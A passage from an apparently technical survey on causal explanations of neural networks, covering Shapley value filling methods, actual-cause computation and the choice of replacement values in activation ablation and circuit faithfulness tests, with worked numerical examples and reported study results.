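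The second test used the flight network. On one flight, the pilot couldn't brake in time on a slippery runway, and the aircraft accelerated sharply after touchdown. The method found strong effects on the sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown from acceleration, pitch and roll up to seven seconds earlier, which agrees with the flight recorder report. It found no clear pattern for a normal flight, whereas the integrated gradients maps looked much the same for both flights. This is encouraging, but the comparison is visual and covers only two flights, and nobody knows the correct attributions for either.

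### Inputs that cause one another

Suppose x₂ in the example causes x₁ through the mechanism x₁ = e − 2x₂, where the background variable e equals 5, 6, 6 and 5 on the four inputs. This mechanism reproduces the table of inputs exactly. Setting x₂ to 1 now changes x₁ to 3, 4, 4 and 3, and the average output is 10.5 instead of 6.5, although the weights and the data are the same in both versions.

Reddy and colleagues add connections among the input neurons. Their example is a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job. In the world, status affects income partly through education and job. They argue that an indirect effect of status may be fair when a direct one is not, so the two need separate measures.

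Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the ordinary layers learn from the recorded inputs. In the second, the network receives only the inputs that no other input causes, computes the rest through the added connections, and trains all its weights. A penalty keeps the computed inputs close to the recorded ones.

On synthetic data with known mechanisms, the new training method had an average error of 0.06 in the total effects, compared with 0.08 for the 2019 method and 0.11 for integrated gradients. The gap was larger for an input that acted only through other inputs, where the new method's error was 0.04 and the 2019 method's was 0.09. On a benchmark of protein measurements, their average errors were 0.22 and 0.71. These comparisons measure error against the effects in the system that generated the data. An ordinary network has no connections between its inputs, so a method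 that correctly reports no indirect effect in that network is still counted as wrong if the system has one. The results support the new training method as a way to learn effects in the world, but they don't show that the older methods misdescribe the networks they explain.

Loftus and colleagues leave the network as it is and use a separate causal model to work out how the other inputs respond when one is changed. In their simulated example, parental income affects graduates' salaries both directly and through school funding. The direct effect is negative, but a random forest, a predictor built from many decision trees, learned a positive one. An accurate explanation of the forest would therefore have been wrong about the sign of the direct effect in the simulated world.

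In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to gradients. They train a second model to predict each input from its causes, then pass part of each input's credit back to those causes. On synthetic data, their rankings of inputs with no causes among the other inputs almost perfectly matched the rankings by do-based effects. They also explained a network that detected whether immune cells had received interferon, a signalling protein. Their method ranked the genes that regulate the response higher than standard integrated gradients did, but was worse at finding the genes whose activity changed most.

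The method can give credit to an input that the network never uses, if that input causes another that the network does use. This makes sense for a biologist looking for the origin of a response, but it would mislead an engineer looking for a fault. Michiels and colleagues accept this and describe their method as "true to the data rather than to the model" and unsuitable for debugging.

### Actual causes

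Effect sizes don't always reveal the reason for a decision. Suppose a network rejects an application whenever at least one of two warning flags is on. If both are on, switching off just one doesn't change the decision, so each flag has an individual effect of zero, although the flags are the only reason for the rejection.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause handles such cases by looking for sets of variables. In Halpern's 2015 version, a set of variables with particular values is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

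- The variables have those values, and the outcome occurs.
- Changing the values can prevent the outcome, if necessary while holding some other variables at the values they actually had.
- No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The two warning flags together are a cause of the rejection, but neither is a cause alone. Unlike an average effect, an actual cause requires a definite outcome, so if the network's output is a number, the analyst must choose a threshold for it.

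*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) computes all such causes for networks whose inputs are yes-or-no variables in a known causal model. In its example, a bank's network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or more as high risk. Changing high expenses to low reduces the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Changing the applicant's negative cashflow alone doesn't bring the score below 0.5, because the causal model then gives the applicant unsecured exposure, which keeps the score high. If exposure is held at its actual value, the same change brings the score below 0.5, so negative cashflow is a second cause.

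A brute-force search must try every candidate set with every choice of other variables to hold fixed, which can mean nearly 3ⁿ combinations for n variables. The new algorithm starts with small sets and skips any that contain a cause it has already found. For each remaining set, it initially leaves open which other variables to hold fixed. It then uses bound propagation, passing lower and upper limits through the causal model and the network, to calculate a range that must contain every possible output. If every output in the range leaves the decision unchanged, the algorithm discards the set. If every output reverses the decision, the set is a cause. Otherwise the algorithm performs the "branch" step of branch-and-bound, in which it takes one undecided variable and calculates new ranges separately for the cases where that variable is held fixed and where it follows its mechanism.

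On randomly generated causal models, the algorithm finished every run with up to 28 variables within the 180-second limit. With 20 variables, brute force took a median of 92.0 seconds and the new algorithm took 5.8. Brute force finished no runs with 22 or more variables. Whenever both finished, they found the same causes. In causal models with ten variables, enlarging the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden neurons hardly affected the running time. The number of input variables limits the algorithm more than the size of the network does, and 28 yes-or-no variables is far fewer than the number of pixels in even a small image.

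Of the completed runs, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause and 18.3% had none. When Strobel and colleagues ignored the causal links between the inputs, they found 59% more causes but recovered only a third of the correct ones. Most of the extra causes changed the outcome but included more variables than necessary, because a change to fewer variables would have spread to the others.

They also studied a network that selects households in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, for a benefits review. Under the programme's rules, ten of the network's 20 inputs follow from the other ten. The network was right for 62.8% of households, barely better than the 60.3% it would get by always giving the more common answer, so the causes explain its decisions but provide little information about real errors in benefits. The flagged households had only 11 distinct profiles, and the algorithm found all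 the causes for each in a median of 4.60 seconds, compared with 43.24 seconds for brute force.

The median number of causes per profile was 23. Treating the inputs as independent raised the median to 50, and 14.9% of the causes found that way no longer reversed the decision once the rules recomputed the dependent inputs. Even the correct list is long for a caseworker to use, and it can include an input such as "eligible", which nobody can change without changing the household's circumstances.

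## Leaving inputs out: Shapley values under different interventions

In the earlier example of two warning flags, switching off either one alone had no effect. Shapley values divide the credit between the flags by also considering what happens when both are off. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised these values in 1953 to share a team's earnings among its members. To explain a network's output, we treat the input features as the team's members and the output as its earnings.

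The calculation requires a value function v(S), which gives the expected output when only the features in the set S are known. We start with no features known and add them one at a time until all are known. Each feature gets credit for the change in v when it joins. Because this credit depends on the order, the Shapley value φᵢ of feature i is its average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

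The sum is over all sets S of features that exclude feature i, where n is the total number of features and |S| is the number in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The Shapley values of all the features add up to the actual output minus v(∅), the expected output when no feature values are known.

For the flags, the output is 1 if the network rejects the application and 0 if it doesn't, and we treat an unknown flag as off. Whichever flag joins first raises v from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each flag comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. If we instead treated an unknown flag as on, v would always be 1 and both flags would get 0.

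*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists three axioms that together single out the Shapley value. Members who contribute equally to every group get equal shares, a member who never adds anything gets zero, and a member's shares in two games add up to its share in the combined game. These axioms apply once we have v, the function that gives each group's value, but they don't specify how to obtain it from a network. A network needs a number for every input, so the analyst must decide how to fill in the inputs left out of a group.

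### Three ways to fill in a missing feature

Let R be the set of features outside S. The three main answers all keep the features in S at their actual values x_S and average the output over possible values x_R of the rest:

- Conditional: v(S) = Σ f(x_S, x_R) P(x_R | x_S)
- Marginal: v(S) = Σ f(x_S, x_R) P(x_R)
- Causal: v(S) = Σ f(x_S, x_R) P(x_R | do(x_S))

The three ways of filling in missing features differ only in how they weight the possible values, as adjustment and ordinary conditioning did in the barometer example. Conditional filling treats the known features as observed, so it gives more weight to values that usually accompany them. Marginal filling, which many authors call interventional, sets the network's known inputs and draws the missing ones from their usual joint distribution. Causal filling applies the do-operator to the known features in the world, so a missing feature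 changes if a known one causes it.

Suppose a network computes f = x₂ from two binary features, x₁ and x₂, which are both 0 half of the time and both 1 the other half. The table shows explanations of the network's output of 1 for the input (1, 1).

| Filling | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1/2) |
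| Causal, feature 1 causes feature 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Causal, feature 2 causes feature 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1/2) |

Only v({1}) varies. If we observe that feature 1 is 1, we know that feature 2 is also 1, so the expected output is 1. If we set the network's first input to 1, the second is still 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the expected output is 1/2. If we set feature 1 in the world, the expected output depends on whether feature 1 causes feature 2.

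In the example network from the earlier sections, the sign of x₁'s Shapley value depends on the filling method. For the input (3, 1), marginal filling gives 0.5 to each feature, while conditional filling gives −0.75 to x₁ and 1.75 to x₂. If x₂ causes x₁ through the earlier mechanism x₁ = e − 2x₂, causal filling gives −1.5 to x₁ and 2.5 to x₂. Each pair adds up to 1, the difference between the network's output of 8 and its average output of 7.

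### The case for setting the inputs

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee brought Shapley values into wide use in 2017 with *A unified approach to interpreting model predictions*, which introduced the SHAP method and showed that it covered six existing ones. They defined v by conditional filling. Conditional distributions are hard to estimate, so their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, approximates them by assuming that the features are independent. In effect, it computes marginal values. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that the approximation was the right quantity all along and the definition was wrong. Their argument has four premises:

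1. We want to explain the number that the program computes, not the real-world outcome that the program predicts.
2. The program's inputs cause its output, and a feature's contribution is the difference that setting its input makes.
3. An input is a separate variable from the feature it records. An applicant's income is one variable, and the number in the income field of a form is another. The two normally match, but someone can type a different number without changing the applicant's income.
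4. Inputs do not cause one another. They are correlated only because the features they record are correlated.

As with the average causal effect of a single input, an intervention on the inputs in S therefore leaves the joint distribution of the others unchanged, so

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

where Y is the program's output and the right-hand side is the marginal value function. No knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world is necessary. Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that a 2016 method, Quantitative Input Influence (QII), already contained these ideas at least implicitly.

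Janzing and colleagues illustrate the fault in conditional filling with the two-feature example above, except that their function uses the first feature and ignores the second. The ignored feature still gets 1/4. This is consistent with the axiom that a member who adds nothing gets zero, because the axiom concerns v, and the conditional v changes when the ignored feature becomes known. But they argue that what matters is whether f depends on the feature.

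The conclusion follows from the premises, and the last two premises are plainly true of most software. The first is more disputable, because people often want an explanation of a prediction to learn about the outcome or the person behind it.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two fillings on linear models, in which each feature xⱼ has a coefficient αⱼ. They took the correct contribution of a feature to be αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]). The marginal values were closer to this contribution in 1,000 runs on simulated data with three correlated features, and again with ten. They were also closer on a smartphone dataset with 561 features. In each of 1,000 runs on that dataset, the researchers picked four features at random and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three.

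However, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula by which αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. Even perfectly calculated conditional values would therefore have counted as errors whenever the features were correlated. The experiment shows how far apart the two fillings can be but can't show which is right.

### Inputs that never occur

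To compute marginal values for f = x₂, we run the network on (1, 0) and (0, 1), even though the two features always agree. The network g = 10x₁ − 9x₂ gives the same output as f on (0, 0) and (1, 1), the only inputs that occur. But its marginal values for (1, 1) are 5 and −4.5, while those for f are 0 and 1/2. The conditional values are (1/4, 1/4) for both networks. Since f and g fit any training data equally well, the marginal values depend on behaviour that training did not determine.

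Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, the third of which is the product of the other two. Almost every marginal sample breaks that relation, and such inputs don't appear in the model's training data. They add that a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a classifier that discriminates on real applicants but behaves harmlessly on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates, which makes the explanation look fair.

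Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how often such inputs lead to wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of them, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden bit. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite bit. A standard outlier detector classified every point correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if those five features had the five largest Shapley values. With marginal filling, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional filling had a much lower error rate.

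Marginal filling did badly because mixing features from different data points breaks the same correlations that an outlier breaks, so the supposedly normal cases used for comparison were often outliers themselves. This is good evidence against marginal filling for outlier detection, where the task is to recognise unusual combinations of features. But conditional filling had an advantage in this comparison, because Frye and colleagues had generated the data and could sample from the exact conditional distributions, which an analyst would normally have to estimate. Kumar and colleagues point out that an exact calculation with d features involves 2ᵈ such distributions.

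### Proxies and fairness audits

Conditional filling gives credit to a feature that the network never uses if that feature is correlated with one it does use. This can help an auditor. In redlining, for example, lenders refuse loans by neighbourhood, which works as a proxy for race. Conditional filling can give credit to race even if the network uses only neighbourhood.

Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Its overall marginal value for sex was zero, but the conditional value barely changed. The zero shows that changing the recorded sex now has little effect on the network's output. It doesn't mean that the predictions became fairer, since nearly all of them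 stayed the same.

Chen and colleagues found a similar difference using health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal Shapley value was zero, but its conditional value was nonzero because it is correlated with the inputs.

The drawback is that conditional values depend on which features the analyst lists. If we extend the f = x₂ example with a third feature that always agrees with the other two, each feature gets 1/6. The original two then total 1/3 instead of 1/2, although the network is the same. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of one function could therefore report different results, depending on whether they count a perfect proxy as a separate feature. Marginal values don't have this problem, because a feature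 that the network ignores gets zero and leaves the others unchanged. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also presents both variants and notes a property that only the marginal one has. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and marginal values a "catch-22" and conclude that Shapley values are a poor general measure of a feature's importance.

### Following effects through the world

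In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes and colleagues agree with Janzing and colleagues that v should use the do-operator, but they reject the separation between inputs and real features. They want an explanation to include features' effects on one another in the world. Marginal values ignore these effects, so a root cause that acts only through other features gets no credit.

One example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, almost entirely by temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Causal Shapley values, which account for the season's effect on the weather, attributed the predictions to both season and temperature and explained the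 two days differently. Both explanations are accurate, but the marginal one describes only how the model responds to the temperature it is given, while the causal one also covers how that temperature came about.

The direction of an arrow matters most when a model predicts a cause from its effects. In a worked example from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), X causes M and M causes Y, and the prediction of M is 0.5X + 0.5Y. When Y is known to be 1, conditional filling gives an expected prediction of 0.889, because a high Y is evidence of a high X. Causal filling gives 0.75, because setting Y does not change X.

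Causal values require a causal graph, and data may not be enough to choose one. In the two-feature example, both directions of the arrow fit the same records but give different values. Heskes and colleagues require only a partial order of the features. For the bicycles, they placed the long-term trend before the season and the season before the weather. For each group of features at the same level, the analyst must also say whether the correlations come from a common cause or from mutual influence. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, requires the same information. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes that the graph is known and that every combination of values can occur, which rules out features that always agree.

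*Causal SHAP* (2025) instead learns the graph from data with the PC algorithm, which tests which variables are independent of one another. This may help when there are many features, but independence tests can't determine which way the arrow points between just two correlated variables.

We can also use causal knowledge to restrict the orders in which features join. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes, as one option, averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If feature 1 causes feature 2 in our example, only one order is left, and with conditional filling the values become (1/2, 0). Heskes and colleagues object that the results are unstable, using the example of a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. For an output of 1, each feature gets 1/4. If we add an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second,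 the asymmetric values change to 0 and 1/2, although nothing in the data or the network has changed.

### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the right way to fill in left-out inputs depends on the purpose of the explanation. They describe marginal Shapley values as "true to the model" and conditional ones as "true to the data", and support each choice with an experiment.

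In the first, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set the top ten to their averages one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, as expected, because the test itself sets inputs. The test shows how to change the model's prediction, but a real applicant who paid off a debt would probably also change several other entries on the form.

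The second experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, and trained a linear model that tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal value, so a biologist looking for genes to test would prefer the conditional ranking here. Alternatively, the researchers could keep the marginal values and train a different kind of linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

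Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, rejects this compromise and argues that conditional filling treats correlation as causation. With two features, the conditional values are the average of two sets of asymmetric values, one for each direction of the arrow. In our example, (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2) average to (1/4, 1/4). The arithmetic is correct, but it holds for any value function, because a Shapley value is by definition an average over both orders. Rozenfeld's criticism is fair when someone reads conditional values as effects, but weaker when they only want to know how informative each feature is about the output.

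Rozenfeld also considers unrealistic inputs a practical problem that analysts can often reduce. More data could help with rare combinations, but it can't show how a model should treat an impossible one, such as his example of a person under 16 who holds a driver's licence.

Two of the three authors of the 2019 argument for marginal filling later took the problem more seriously. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, keep the intervention but discard unrealistic inputs:

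v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z]

Z is a set of realistic inputs, which a separately trained classifier can identify. Changes to the network outside Z no longer affect the explanation, so the attack on KernelSHAP fails. However, a feature the network ignores can get credit again. In the two-feature example, if Z contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), setting the first input to 1 leaves (1, 1) as the only permitted input, so v({1}) is 1. The Shapley values are then (1/4, 1/4), the same as with conditional filling. When features are less strongly correlated, Z excludes fewer combinations and the method stays closer to marginal filling.

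### The same choice in other methods

Many explanation methods that don't mention the do-operator also have to fill in missing features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods by three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarise the results. The behaviour might be a single prediction or the average error on a dataset. The summary might be a Shapley value or the change after removing one feature.

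The table lists some ways to remove a feature. The last column shows the Shapley values each one gives for f = x₂ at the input (1, 1).

| Replacement for a missing feature | Methods that use it | Result for f = x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Occlusion, RISE | (0, 1) |
| A default value, here the mean | LIME for images | (0, 1/2) |
| A draw from a uniform distribution | IME, 2010 version | (0, 1/2) |
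| A separate draw from each feature's own distribution | QII | (0, 1/2) |
| A joint draw from the data (marginal) | KernelSHAP, permutation tests | (0, 1/2) |
| A draw that depends on the known features (conditional) | SHAP as first defined, SAGE | (1/4, 1/4) |
| None, because a new model learns without the feature | IME, 2009 version | (1/4, 1/4) |

IME, QII, SHAP, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP (a version for decision trees) all use Shapley values to explain a single prediction. They differ only in how they remove features. The four middle rows agree here because the example is so simple. Drawing missing features separately or jointly can give different results when at least two of them are correlated.

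Covert and colleagues prefer conditional filling because it is the only option consistent with the axioms of probability when v(S) is meant to be a prediction from partial information. It also lets them interpret the results as amounts of information. An experiment by Frye and colleagues supports this interpretation. They used survey answers about ten drugs to predict whether people had taken LSD, and trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 possible sets of features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature matched the conditional values of a single model trained on all ten features. Neither the argument nor the experiment contradicts Janzing and colleagues, because they want v(S) to be the result of an intervention on the program rather than a prediction.

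*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls marginal filling the most common choice, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that it is the default in recent releases of widely used software. Researchers are still working on conditional values, and the second paper addresses the lack of reliable confidence intervals for them. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws each missing feature separately, even though it produces more impossible inputs than ordinary marginal filling. How clear users find an explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether the inputs behind it are realistic.

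*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the value function as often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation and asks researchers to report it. Writing "do" in the formula isn't enough to identify the value function. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) uses do(X_S = x_S) for marginal filling, where the operator sets some of the model's inputs without affecting the others. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) uses the same operator on a causal model of the process that generated the data, where setting one feature can change others. The two formulas look almost identical but can give different values for the same prediction.

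## Setting an internal activation: which value to use

Leaving an input out of an explanation means replacing it with another number, and the same problem arises inside the network. It is hard to say which value v in an intervention do(h = v) on a hidden activation h represents the absence of the neuron. Researchers mostly use six kinds of value. The table applies each to h₂ in the example network for the base input (3, 1), where h₂ is 2 and the output is 8. Since h₁ stays at 4, the output after each intervention is 4 + 4 × ReLU(h₂ − 1).

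| Replacement for h₂ | Value | Output | Change | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4 | −4 | What if the neuron outputs nothing? |
| Mean over the four inputs | 1.25 | 5 | −3 | What if the neuron stops responding to the input? |
| Own value plus noise of +2 or −2 | 4 or 0 | 16 or 4 | +2 on average | How does the output react to a disturbance of this size? |
| Value on a randomly drawn input (resampling) | 2, 3, 0 or 0 | 8, 12, 4 or 4 | −1 on average | What if the neuron responds to an unrelated input? |
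| Value on the source input (4, 1) (interchange) | 3 | 12 | +4 | How much of the difference between two inputs passes through the neuron? |
| Constant with the lowest average error (optimal) | 1.75 | 7 | −1 | How well could the network do without the neuron's information? |

The neuron and the base input are the same in every row, yet the effect ranges from −4 to +4.

### What each value removes

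Zeroing is the simplest ablation, and it has a natural meaning for h₂ because a ReLU neuron outputs zero when it is inactive. Most other components have no such inactive state. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that we have no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a network. Suppose the example network stored h₂ − 2 instead of h₂, and the next neuron added the 2 back. Every output would stay the same, but zeroing the stored value would leave the output for (3, 1) at 8. Mean ablation would still lower it to 5, because subtracting 2 from every value also subtracts 2 from the mean.

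*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an activation into its average and a deviation that depends on the input. For h₂ on (3, 1), the average is 1.25 and the deviation is 0.75. Zeroing removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The average depends on the reference set, so the effect of mean ablation does too. Setting h₂ to 1.25 lowers the output by 3. Over only the two inputs with x₂ = 1, the mean of h₂ is 2.5, and setting h₂ to that value raises the output by 2.

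Resampling uses only values that the activation actually takes. Its individual effects are 0, +4, −4 and −4, so a researcher who reports only their average, −1, loses most of the information.

An interchange intervention, usually called activation patching, sets an activation to the value it has on a chosen source input. The outputs for (3, 1) and (4, 1) differ by 5, and 4 of those 5 units pass through h₂. Each transformer layer has a feed-forward module, or MLP, which processes each position separately. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) ran a sound-classifying transformer on a recording of rain but replaced the first MLP's output with the one it had produced for a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the prediction changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. Patching the second or third MLP instead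 also changed the prediction.

The choice of source input determines which components an interchange intervention can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". A source prompt about the Louvre helps locate the components that handle the landmark, while an Italian translation helps locate those that handle the language. Neither source can reveal a component that behaves identically on the source and original prompts, even if the answer depends on that component.

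Adding noise is a soft intervention, because the new value still depends on the old one. The effect on the average output depends on the size of the noise. In the example, noise of ±1 gives outputs of 4 and 12, which average to the original 8, while noise of ±2 raises the average by 2.

### The constant that does the least damage

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduces the method in the last row of the table to measure how well a model could perform a task without a given component. The replacement value must carry no information about the input. Zero, mean and resampled values all meet this requirement, but they can hurt performance in two ways. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing adds misleading information, so the network treats the input as a different one or has to process a combination of activations that never occurred in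 training.

Only deletion reflects the component's importance, so Li and Janson choose the constant that keeps the total damage as low as possible:

a* = argmin_a E[ L(M_{h←a}(X), M(X)) ]

Here M(X) is the original output, M_{h←a}(X) is the output with h set to a, and L measures how much the two outputs differ. They prove that no replacement independent of the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. A random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses of individual constants, and the best constant's loss cannot be higher than that average.

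For h₂ and squared error, the average loss over the four inputs is 22 with resampling, 20 with zero, 15 with the mean and 11 with the optimal constant. Half of the damage from resampling is therefore spoofing, on Li and Janson's account. No formula gives the optimal constant for a language model, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

The comparison used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", for which the correct answer is "John". For the median attention head or MLP, setting the activation to the optimal constant gave 11.1% of the loss from setting it to zero, 33.0% of the loss from using the mean and 17.7% of the loss from resampling.

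These ratios show how much the damage depends on the replacement value, but they cannot show that the optimal constant measures importance best, because that constant is chosen to minimize loss. Li and Janson also ranked the components by importance and compared each ranking with one from interchange interventions, in which the source prompt had different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal constants, about 0.83 for the mean and for resampling, and 0.590 for zero. These correlations are better evidence for the optimal constant if one accepts the interchange ranking as a standard. Interchange needs a well-matched second prompt, which is hard to construct for many tasks, while an optimal constant can be fitted for any task with a loss function.

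### When zero and the mean agree

Several recent studies repeated an ablation with a different replacement value and found little difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add 1 to every sum. Ablating certain attention heads removed the extra 1, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value matched to the individual prompt. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 points, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3. Ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6 points.

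Agreement between the results of zero and mean ablation is informative only if the mean differs from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the effects of the two ablations on grammatical judgements in seven models. The effects correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In those five models, the mean activations were within about a ten-thousandth of zero, so the two ablations were practically the same intervention. In GPT-2, the means were often far from zero.

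An attention head can also have less effect when researchers give it realistic values. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) examined a model that predicts redshift, a measure of how much a galaxy's light has stretched on its way to us. Zeroing one head gave it values that it never takes on real galaxies, so the researchers also replaced the head's output with its output for another galaxy that had almost the same true redshift but a different predicted redshift. If the head alone were responsible for the difference, this swap would move the prediction all the way to the other galaxy's. The typical gap between the two predictions was about 0.035, but the average shift was only 0.0009 in one direction and 0.0004 in the other.

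Whether heads are ablated alone or together can matter more than the value they are set to. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searched GPT-2 small for backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. It ranked the heads in two ways and scored each ranking's accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.603 with zero, 0.753 with the mean, 0.691 with resampling and 0.699 with random noise of matching mean and spread. Ranking them by their effect when other heads were also ablated scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four values. A backup head does little while the main heads still work, so none of the four values made up for ablating the heads one at a time.

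### Scores for whole circuits

The value matters more when researchers ablate most of a network at once. A circuit is a set of components that supposedly performs a task on its own. To test one, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the performance survives. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, write the test as

F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)) for every activation a outside the circuit

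where ã is the replacement value. The circuit's faithfulness is the extent to which F reproduces the full model's behaviour, often as a percentage of the original output.

Suppose someone claims that h₂ and k form the circuit behind the output of 8 for (3, 1). We can test the claim by ablating h₁, but the score depends on the value we set h₁ to, even though the claim and the network stay the same. Setting h₁ to zero gives an output of 4 and a score of 50%. Setting it to its mean of 4 gives a score of 100%, and setting it to 5, its value on (4, 1), gives 112.5%.

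Miller and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Its discoverers had reported a score of 87%, using mean ablation of whole components at specified positions in the text. Scores fell when Miller and colleagues used resampling instead of the mean or ablated at every position, and rose substantially when they ablated connections instead of whole components. The version of the test that best matched the discoverers' description gave a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the correct name a larger advantage than the full model did.

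Part of this variation arises because the circuit's task depends on the ablation. Mean ablation over prompts that all call for a name preserves whatever prepares the model to output a name, so the circuit only has to determine which one. Under zero ablation, the circuit must also determine that a name should come next.

Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so its correct circuit is known. At each position, the program outputs the fraction of the characters so far that are "x". One connection in the network carries only information about position, which is the same for every text. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary, whereas zeroing destroys the information and makes the connection essential. An earlier study had tested three search algorithms that used or approximated resampling, but had graded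 them against the circuit that zero ablation requires. All three fell short in that study but were perfect when graded against the circuit for resampling.

However, different tasks do not explain all of the variation. The score for the GPT-2 circuit also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and it depended on whether the researchers averaged before or after computing percentages. It varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Stating the task more carefully would not remove these weaknesses in the measurement.

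Li and Janson searched for circuits in the same model using several kinds of replacement value. For circuits with 1,000 connections, optimal constants gave a loss 32% lower than interchange values, 62% lower than means and 88% lower than resampling. They conclude that small circuits explain more of the behaviour than earlier tests suggested. That may be right, but the method fits the constants for all the ablated components together, so the constants might compensate for something the circuit lacks. This makes the test easier to pass than tests that use the other replacement values.

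Newer work still finds large differences between replacement values. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used interchange values to find circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions. Under mean ablation, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) validated its circuits with mean ablation and reports that the resampling requirement of causal scrubbing, a stricter test, was much harder to satisfy.

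*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) adds a second test, which ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model intact. If the circuit is complete, performance should fall to the level of a model with every component ablated. Both tests set ablated activations to the mean, and the paper writes this as a do-expression. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures how the effect of a fixed set of heads changes with the replacement value. This is more useful than a single score because readers can see whether a conclusion depends on that value.

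### Tracing facts with noise

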